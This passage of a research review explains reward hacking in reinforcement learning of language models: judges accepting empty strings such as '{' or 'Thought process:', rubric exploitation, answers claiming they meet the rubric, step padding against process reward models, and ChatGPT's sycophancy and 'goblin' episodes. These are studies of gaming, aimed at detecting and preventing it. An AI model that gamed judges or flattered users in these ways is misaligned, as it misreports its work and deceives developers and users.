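Zhao and colleagues then took ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a full stop, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages, and submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets, so every acceptance was a false positive. They also compared the judges with human annotators on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

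| Judge | Agreement with people on ordinary answers | Empty answers accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| General-Verifier (fine-tuned judge) | 0.70 | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| Multi-sub RM (fine-tuned judge) | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM-7B (repaired judge) | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

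The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model agrees with people more often than the 7-billion one, yet it accepts about five times as many empty answers. Both can be true because the agreement test used answers that a competent model wrote in the normal way, and few of those are empty. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 accepted 12.4% and 6.0% of empty answers on average, but Claude accepted a single blank space on 58% of competition problems from the MATH dataset. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a later audit shows that newer ones vary a lot.

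Zhao and colleagues suggest that large models used as judges accept blank answers because they solve the question themselves, find that their own solution matches the reference, and reply YES with little attention to the policy's answer. One result supports this: removing the question from the prompt cut the 72-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 88% to zero on a set of grade-school problems. On open-domain questions, however, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%. The explanation also fits Llama poorly, because Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of empty answers to olympiad-level problems, most of which a model of that size surely cannot solve.

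Asking the judge to reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts does not reliably fix the problem. On one general question set, this reduced the 72-billion-parameter model's rate of accepting wrong answers from 51% to 5%. On the grade-school problems, it raised that model's rate from 88% to 96% and the 7-billion-parameter model's rate from 13% to 88%.

Differences in the prompt can make two studies of the same model appear to contradict each other. Huang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-72B on empty symbols, and it accepted 0.4% of them. Their prompt for this model left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. It seems best to treat a false-positive rate as a property of the model and prompt together, so anyone who edits the prompt should measure the rate again.

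### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues fixed this by training judges on examples of the mistake. They added 20,000 new examples to 160,000 existing judgements. Each new example contained only the first sentence of a model's solution and was labelled NO. A typical one is "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", with no calculation after it. None of the ten test strings appeared in the new examples. The resulting judges, called Master-RMs, accepted almost no empty answers and judged ordinary ones as well as before.

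Multi-sub RM is a judge trained from the same starting model on the same 160,000 judgements, but without the added examples. This ordinary fine-tuning reduced the average false-positive rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, which was most of the improvement. The added examples mainly removed the remaining failures, such as an 11% acceptance rate for "Thought process:" on open-domain questions.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that these judges are safe to use in training, but they report no training run against one. They tested the judges on a fixed list of strings, which is a much easier test than a policy that tries millions of variations and keeps whatever earns reward. They also searched 1.5 million sentences and dictionary entries for text similar to the known strings. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half of the grade-school problems, "Solution:" on 37% and "The solution" on 8%, so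 small differences in wording can change the rate several times over.

### A more accurate judge that was easier to exploit

Huang and colleagues trained policies against a fine-tuned judge, and the result was worse than with the original judge. They started from the same small DeepSeek model that had worked well in combination with the checker. They had it judge a set of answers several times, kept the judgements that matched GPT-4o's, and fine-tuned it on about 20,000 of these. The fine-tuned judge was better by ordinary standards, with average recall rising from 49% to 62% and precision from 68% to 73% on the answers that the checker had rejected.

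For about 450 training steps, the policy's reward and GPT-4o's independent ratings of its answers moved together. Then the reward jumped and GPT-4o's ratings fell steeply, because the policy had begun to answer with a single character such as "{" or with long strings of gibberish. Even the best checkpoint scored only 55.6, below the 57.3 reached with the original judge. On the science dataset, the policy trained with the fine-tuned judge scored 35.9 on a test of graduate-level questions, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4. Training with the checker alone raised the score to 41.4.

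The original judge wasn't robust either. Huang and colleagues tested both judges with 13 kinds of deceptive answer on 471 problems. The original accepted empty symbols 24% of the time, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge, and accepted gibberish more often, at 21% compared with 11%. Yet the policy never exploited the original judge. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies weren't strong enough to find its weaknesses, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that the same starting policy found the fine-tuned judge's weaknesses.

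The fine-tuned judge's prompt also included the question, while the original judge's did not. Given how much the question mattered in Zhao and colleagues' tests, this might explain some of the difference between them. Fine-tuning does not always backfire. Another fine-tuned judge, General-Verifier, led to better results than the checker alone on both the science questions and a second maths dataset.

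Huang and colleagues had more success with xVerify-3B, a judge trained to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts throughout a run of about 550 steps. They think written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more opportunity to influence the judge. That can only be part of the explanation, because the large Qwen and Llama judges in Zhao and colleagues' main tests also replied with just YES or NO, yet accepted most empty answers. Training on many labelled verdicts may matter more than the format.

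### Which flaw a policy finds first

A false-positive rate shows how the judge would respond to a pattern (a recognisable kind of empty or deceptive answer), but a policy that never writes the pattern never collects the reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether combining the two could predict what a policy will exploit. Let $m$ be the policy's propensity, meaning how often it writes the pattern before training, and $f$ the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. Their product is the pattern's exposure. With 256 answers in each training step,

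$$\text{expected rewards per step}=256\,m\,f$$

| Pattern | Propensity $m$ | False-positive rate $f$ | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 30% | 3.1 |
| B | 1% | 90% | 2.3 |
| C | 2% | 70% | 3.6 |

The judge accepts B most often and the policy produces A most often, but C collects the most rewards, so checking only the judge or only the policy would draw attention to the wrong pattern. Each reward also makes the rewarded pattern more common, so an early lead tends to grow.

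Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. They used 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues. Their seven judges included both of those that Huang and colleagues compared. They measured each false-positive rate by submitting one exact string per pattern as the answer to 471 problems.

Before any special training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 patterns, so its own propensities were far too low for the experiment. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with the deceptive strings. They made three versions of the policy, and each pattern made up 0.3% of the examples in one version, 1.2% in another and 4.0% in the third. This design separates the effect of propensity from that of the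 judge's false-positive rate. They then measured the actual propensities from 4,000 sampled answers and recorded all the exposure scores before reinforcement learning began.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 GRPO steps, with the judge as the only source of reward. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 held-out problems twice. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of these answers that showed the pattern and were wrong but accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

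Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to spread rapidly had the highest exposure. It had the highest false-positive rate in 6 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, like C in the table, it had neither. These 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent.

A second measure, AUROC, covers all the patterns and not just the first. It is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is guessing. On the 24 runs with the four main judges:

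| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

The false-positive rate does well here because there are many patterns that judges hardly ever accept, and it correctly rules those out. Exposure adds a modest 0.037 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.055) and is mainly useful for picking out the first winner from the remaining patterns. Accuracy did worse than guessing, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding, although with four judges, one unusual judge can produce such a figure.

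The new runs also used Huang and colleagues' two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted the exact string "{" on 63% of problems, and the original accepted it on 13%. Averages over many kinds of empty symbol had hidden most of this gap. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three. That was the only run with the original judge in which a pattern's exposure was high enough. Lyu and colleagues kept the judges' different prompts, so the reason for the gap between them is still unclear.

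Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. No pattern in the main runs took off with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step, and doubling the expected rewards roughly halved the time to takeoff. By the fitted formula, a pattern with 3.1 expected rewards per step would take off around step 90, and one with 2.3 around step 120.

Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten further runs. In four, a rule rejected one pattern outright, to imitate a patch to the judge. The pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in three of these runs, and the pattern with the highest false-positive rate in none. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose the pairs so that exposure ranked them differently from one of its two factors. The pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six runs, and exploitation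 began within the predicted window each time. This is strong evidence that both factors matter. But they only trained starting policies whose top exposure was at least 1.3 times the next, so the six successes don't show how well the method works when the exposures are closer.

The first pattern to succeed may not last. In three of those six runs, the other planted pattern had taken over by step 300, and in each case the judge accepted that pattern more often. Once pattern A fills most of a group, the average reward is close to A's acceptance rate of 30%. B is accepted 90% of the time, so it usually scores well above that average when the policy still writes it. A rarely written pattern with a very high false-positive rate therefore remains a risk even if it ranks low on exposure at the start.

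### Why hard problems are more dangerous

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the untrained policy solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. The policy exploited the judge only in runs on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, it exploited the judge on the hard set in 7 pairs and on the easy set in none. On the easy set, even patterns with 9.4 expected rewards per step did not lead to exploitation.

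Part of the reason is the way GRPO computes the advantage. Suppose the judge accepts a fraction $p$ of a group of eight answers. The average reward is $p$, so an accepted answer is $1-p$ above average. Dividing by the sample standard deviation, $\sqrt{8p(1-p)/7}$, gives the advantage of an accepted answer:

$$\hat A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-p)}{8p}}$$

If the judge accepts one answer in eight, $p=0.125$ and the advantage is $\sqrt{6.125}\approx 2.47$. If it accepts seven, $p=0.875$ and the advantage is $\sqrt{0.125}\approx 0.35$. The same accepted "{" therefore gets seven times the advantage when it is the group's only success as when it is one of seven. (The earlier examples divided by the population standard deviation, which gives 2.65 and 0.38 but the same ratio.) In the first ten steps of the actual runs, the easily fooled judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on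 easy ones, so the advantage of an accepted answer was only about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

Training reinforces a pattern, on average, only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts a particular string 60% of the time, the string does much better than the policy's usual answer on hard problems, where the judge accepts 20% of all answers. On easy problems, where the judge accepts 65%, the string does slightly worse than an honest attempt, and training should discourage it.

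Lyu and colleagues turn this into a second score, which multiplies the propensity by the expected advantage:

$$m\,\frac{f-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mostly because it gives low scores to patterns on easy problems. They treat it as a secondary analysis, but it seems like the more sensible score to use. With $p=0.2$, pattern A from the table scores 0.010 and pattern B 0.018, which reverses the order that exposure gives. Something similar happened in the one patched run where exposure failed. It had favoured a pattern with a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge was accepting 26% of all answers anyway, and the pattern never took off. (The new score didn't name the right winner in that run either.)

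The two sets of problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference between them. Still, the arithmetic gives a result in the same direction as the earlier Bayes' rule calculation of the hacked share.

### What planting the patterns leaves open

When Lyu and colleagues left the patterns out of the fine-tuning, three runs on hard problems against the most easily fooled judge produced no exploitation in 300 steps. In another run without the patterns, against Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge, the policy wrote only 5 deceptive answers out of 76,800. The experiments therefore show which pattern becomes dominant once several are common enough to compete, but provide much less evidence about how a pattern becomes common.

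Yet the policies in the two earlier studies discovered these tricks without anyone planting them. Those policies were larger, with 7 billion parameters, and lacked the instruction training that Lyu and colleagues' policy had received. Huang and colleagues also scored 8,192 answers per step, so their policy had written about 3.7 million answers by the time it began exploiting the judge, which gave even very rare patterns many chances to appear. But Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed within roughly 120,000 answers, not many more than in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs. Perhaps it already tended to write an opening phrase and stop. No one reported how often it did this before reinforcement learning, so we can't check whether exposure would have predicted the collapse.

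A larger policy might also find patterns outside the 14, and this kind of audit would miss them because it only tests strings that someone thought to include. The 14 patterns are also all crude. None of them covers a wrong solution with a plausible final answer, which a judge might accept even if it rejects every string with no content. Results for newer judges are mixed. Lyu and colleagues audited two Qwen models released in 2026 with the same prompt. One accepted "{" on 85% of problems and almost nothing else, while the other accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5%, "True" on 0.4% and none of the other strings.

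## Rubric scores that rise without better answers

Many useful questions have no reference answer. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets could get several good replies with very different wording. Developers often train a policy on such questions using a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or not met. The rubric gives partial credit and lets people see why an answer got its score. But a rubric may have 20 or 30 criteria, which gives the judge many more chances to make a mistake. Whoever wrote the rubric may also have left out something important. Either problem can raise the reward without improving the answers.

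### From criteria to a reward

Give each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the judge marks it as met and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Some rubrics also have criteria with negative weights, for faults that should cost points.

Suppose the rubric for the ibuprofen question has three criteria, and the policy answers: "Ibuprofen can raise your blood pressure, so ask your pharmacist before you take it."

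| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that it can harm the kidneys when combined with some blood pressure drugs | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | Met | Met |
| Makes no false medical claims | 2 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.5** | **1.0** |

The answer meets only half of the first criterion, but the lenient judge gives it full credit. A longer answer that also explains the kidney risk gets 1.0 from both judges. In a GRPO group scored by the lenient judge, the two answers have the same advantage, so training does not favor the one that explains the risk.

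### A weak judge and a strong one

The most detailed study of this problem is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) from the data company Scale AI. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

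To check the rewards, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel's scores were not used in training. Under the weak judge, the reward rose steeply in both subjects while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and was 0.36 near the end, so the policy improved, but only for the first half of training.

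Mahmoud and colleagues measured the wrong credits on 300 test questions every 25 steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met since the previous check, and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

This differs from the hacked share because it leaves out credits that the policy already had at the previous check.

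| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel judged that nearly two-thirds of what the policy appeared to have just learned was missing from its answers. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did no better. For them, this share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

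A weakness of the measure is that a criterion can become newly credited just because the policy happens to word its answer differently from last time. As real improvement slows, these chance credits make up more of the new credits, which could raise the rate without any further learning. The runs with the strong judge are only a partial check on this, since those policies kept improving for longer.

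HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, gives better evidence that the answers got worse. A different model, GPT-4.1, graded answers to 1,000 of the conversations. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this as losing 25% of the gain, but the figure calculated from their scores is 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

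In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a larger decline with Qwen3-8B, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. On the hard part of HealthBench, the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31% near step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The two studies share an author, a company and a source of rubrics, so this is not a fully independent replication. Yang and colleagues also tried leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no single criterion is rewarded every time. This reduced the fall on science questions to 18 and 16 points, which helped but left most of the decline.

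Mahmoud and colleagues describe their panel as a stronger reference, not ground truth. They compared the panel's members and the training judges with medical and science experts' marks on about 3,200 criteria per subject, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal importance to getting passes and fails right. By this test, the strong training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was about as good as the panel's members (80 against 79 to 81), and the weak one, GPT-4o-mini, was not far behind (75 to 76). The panel may well have rejected some credits because it was too strict or because its three members made the same mistake. Each setting also had only one training run.

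### Three kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described the fault in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. They fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The judge accepts one part of a requirement with several parts, as in the ibuprofen example. A missing half of an "A and B" criterion was the most common single fault, at 32.9% of all cases.
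- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The judge gives credit for something that the answer never states. For instance, it infers a reason for a recommendation when the answer contains only the recommendation.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a related idea in place of the required one, or gives credit because the answer is on the right topic.

The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, but the gap in the number of undeserved credits grew. The weak judge gave two to four times as many as the strong one on the untrained model's answers, and about seven times as many over the training runs. The two counts use slightly different rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that judges with fairly similar accuracy before training can differ more once a policy has adapted to them.

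The first fault is surprising because the judges had instructions to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, except for lists of examples introduced by "such as" or "including". Splitting compound criteria into separate ones seems like an obvious fix, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test it, and it would do little for the other two faults.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

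Running a panel of three large models throughout training takes a lot of compute. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics.

They first put the rubric into the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each question. Then they calculate how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric in the prompt and without it. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

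$$\Delta=\ell_{\text{without rubric}}-\ell_{\text{with rubric}}$$

For example, if the averages are −1.3 without the rubric and −1.0 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is negative on average, and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with it. Those answers are a sensible target because, in medicine, the panel gave even the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the best score that the policy trained with the weak judge reached without the rubric.

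In both runs with the weak judge, the gap moved towards zero until partway through training, then levelled off or reversed. In all four main runs, the gap was at its best within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it never gave a reason to stop. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while choosing the one with the highest training reward lost up to 1.81%.

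The measure detects when the policy stops getting closer to meeting the rubric's criteria. It doesn't identify which criteria the judge is misreading. It also can't detect that the rubric is incomplete, because the measure's target answers come from the same rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge could apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse answer. To separate this failure from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical run with the strong judge and compared the final policy with the untrained model on 500 questions. When the panel judged with the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

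| Rating without the rubric | Untrained model | After training with the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and contained more false claims. This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on criteria that check whether claims are true or that something undesirable is absent. Adding a paragraph could therefore raise the score a lot but lower it very little. Listing the facts a good answer should contain is also much easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong or bloated.

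During training, the share of "containing" criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of "avoiding" criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. The share met for safety disclaimers rose the most, from 26% to 60%. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses "rubric exploitation" to describe answers that score well but violate the rubric's spirit, and notes that a policy can meet such a safety criterion by adding a stock disclaimer without otherwise addressing safety.

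Better judges reduce this problem too, but don't remove it. Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Even in science, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons.

The exact preference rates depend on the rubric-free judges' instructions, which listed conciseness as a quality, asked them to count false claims, and told them to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. These criteria are reasonable for medical advice, but they make long answers more likely to lose. No human readers took part in this comparison. The effect was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. There, the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the comparisons without a tie. The fall in factual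 correctness is the most worrying result, because correctness, unlike length, is hardly a matter of taste.

### Answers that praise themselves

Some policies get high rubric scores by stating that their answers meet the rubric. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained policies on science rubrics with an ordinary judge, Qwen3-32B. One task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. One policy's answer described a derivation without giving it, and included statements that it was at least 7,000 words long and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave this answer a perfect 1.000, but gave only 0.648 to another policy's answer that had equations written out.

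After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of the first policy's answers. When the same judge marked the flagged answers again, with an instruction not to give credit for claims alone, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Only 1.7% of the second policy's answers contained self-praise, and its average barely changed.

Before reinforcement learning, the first policy had learned to copy complete answers that a larger model wrote while it could see the rubric. The second had learned from the token probabilities that the larger model assigned to the policy's own answers. Copying may have made the first policy more likely to talk about its own compliance, but Wang, Shi and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The size of the correction is also uncertain, because the new instruction may have made the judge stricter in other ways. The second policy is a poor control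 for this because so few of its answers were marked a second time.

### Adding a known bias to a judge

In an ordinary training run, several judge biases act at once, and no one knows exactly when the policy began to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment designed to avoid both problems. One judge scores the answer against the rubric, which gives the clean score, and a second judge checks only for a chosen feature. The policy's reward is the clean score, plus 0.5 if the feature is present. Because the two parts are separate, researchers can see when the total reward rises but the clean score does not.

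They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. For each dataset they tried four biases: particular words or phrases, a warm and reassuring tone, self-praise, and a fixed format. They dated the start of hacking to the point where there was both a clear gap between total and clean reward and frequent use of the favored feature in the highest-scoring answers.

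| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Words or phrases | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Words or phrases | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The damage was clearest for self-praise. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without the added bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

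Wang, Hao and colleagues explain the different starting times with the odds ratio in the last column. It compares the odds that the feature appears in good answers (a clean score above 0.5) with the odds that it appears in the rest, over the first 60 steps. If the feature appears in 10% of good answers and 20% of the others, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, so the ratio is (1/9)/(1/4), or about 0.44. When the ratio is high, the clean reward already favours answers with the feature, so training makes it more common before the bonus has much effect. This resembles the leakage term in Moya and colleagues' theory, where an update towards correct answers also favours accepted errors. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the clean reward initially discouraged it.

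Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the ratio was higher. The pattern doesn't hold across all six runs, because the run with the highest ratio was the third to start hacking. The ratio can also depend on how many steps it is measured over. For the format bias, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. With only six runs, the explanation is plausible but not well established. It also doesn't account for how often the policy produces the feature to begin with, which mattered a great deal in Lyu and colleagues' experiments on short deceptive answers.

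That omission may matter for the reassuring tone on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench, the two settings where no hacking appeared. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the policy rarely produced these features on those datasets and might have found them with longer training, but they did not test this. Still, the two runs show that a policy can go a whole run without exploiting a bias worth half a point of reward.

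CHERRL also provides a test for detectors. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that searches a training log for the step at which hacking began. The agent is given the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the bonus or the clean score. It compares early and late answers, proposes a possible shortcut, counts how often it occurs, and narrows down when it became common.

The best version of the specialised agent placed the start of hacking inside the reference range in four of the six runs and missed the range by 5 and 6 steps in the other two. The ranges were between 4 and 142 steps wide, so some targets were much easier than others. A general coding agent using the same language model missed the ranges by 80 steps in total, compared with 11 for the specialised agent. Simple monitors that looked at a fixed sample of steps raised no alarm in three runs. The specialised agent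 was less reliable at naming the fault. For example, in the run that rewarded a reassuring tone, it reported padding with comments about the answer. The comparison covered only the six runs where hacking occurred, so it did not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run.

### Flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

Developers rarely publish details of the rewards they use in products, but OpenAI has described two that went wrong. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

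According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The reward at fault therefore measured user approval, and OpenAI doesn't mention a rubric. Answers written during training have no user ratings yet, so the reward presumably came from a model that predicts ratings, although OpenAI doesn't describe one. Such a model could predict approval perfectly and still give flattery high scores, because some users like being agreed with. This failure is closer to an incomplete rubric than to a judge that applies its rubric incorrectly. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment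 and did not report a test that removed only the new reward.

The usual checks before release mostly missed the problem. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But the new reward encouraged user approval, so the trial tended to miss much the same flaws as the training. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

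In a second, better-documented case, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward was meant to encourage a playful style, but in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it gave answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher scores than other answers to the same problem. It was rewarding a surface sign of playfulness instead of playfulness itself. OpenAI doesn't say whether the scores came from a prompted judge or a trained reward model.

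The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The rest appeared in other answers, even though the reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions as with them. This fits Li and colleagues' toy experiments, in which a rewarded error spread from one prompt to another through shared parameters. The habit also spread through the data, because some of the model's answers became examples for later fine-tuning, which strengthened it.

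OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and had the same habit, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to mention goblins.

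## Scoring each step of the reasoning

Suppose a ten-step solution to a maths problem goes wrong at step six. A checker that compares final answers gives it 0, and GRPO then gives all ten steps the same negative advantage, including the five correct ones. A lucky guess gets full reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that training on final answers teaches models to guess and verify, because doing so always gets more reward than giving up.

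A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In principle, it can identify the step where the reasoning goes wrong and avoid rewarding a correct answer reached by luck. However, some policies trained this way have learned to write steps that score well but don't solve the problem.

### How padding pays

A process reward model learns from solutions with a label on every step. People wrote the labels in PRM800K, a widely used public dataset. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) produced labels automatically. A language model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A "correct" label shows that the solution can still succeed, but not that the step helped. A step like "Let's continue" will usually count as correct because it does no harm.

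In the standard update, the return for step $t$ is the sum of its own score and all later ones:

$$G_t=\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma^{\,i-t}\,r_i$$

With $\gamma=1$, a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 gets a total of 1.9. The third step scores low because it contains an error. If the policy adds five empty steps that score 0.9 each, the total rises to 6.4, but the error remains and the lowest score is still 0.2.

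Gao and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5, and each step earned a score of at most 1, so six empty steps scored at 0.9 earned more than a correct answer. The policy began writing many short steps, such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", and later single words and emoji. The process reward model gave some of the later steps only 0.12 to 0.20, but these still added to the total, which reached 146 for one answer.

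They tried two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

$$r'_k=\min(r_k-\eta,\;0)$$

A good step then gets a reward of zero and a bad one gets a negative reward, so padding can't raise the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, giving $r_k-r_{k+1}$. The last step gets zero, because the checker already covers the final answer, and the second-last keeps its full score. When the update adds up the differences from step $k$ onwards, everything cancels except $r_k$, so later padding doesn't affect the return.

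| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH test set |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9% |
| Correct final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer plus raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer plus Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from the end of the first of five passes through the data, before the policy got even worse. The repairs prevent the collapse, but they add less than one percentage point to what the checker achieves alone. Simpler remedies did worse in tests on artificial solutions, where subtracting a fixed penalty per step or dividing the reward by length could still rank a repetitive solution above a correct one.

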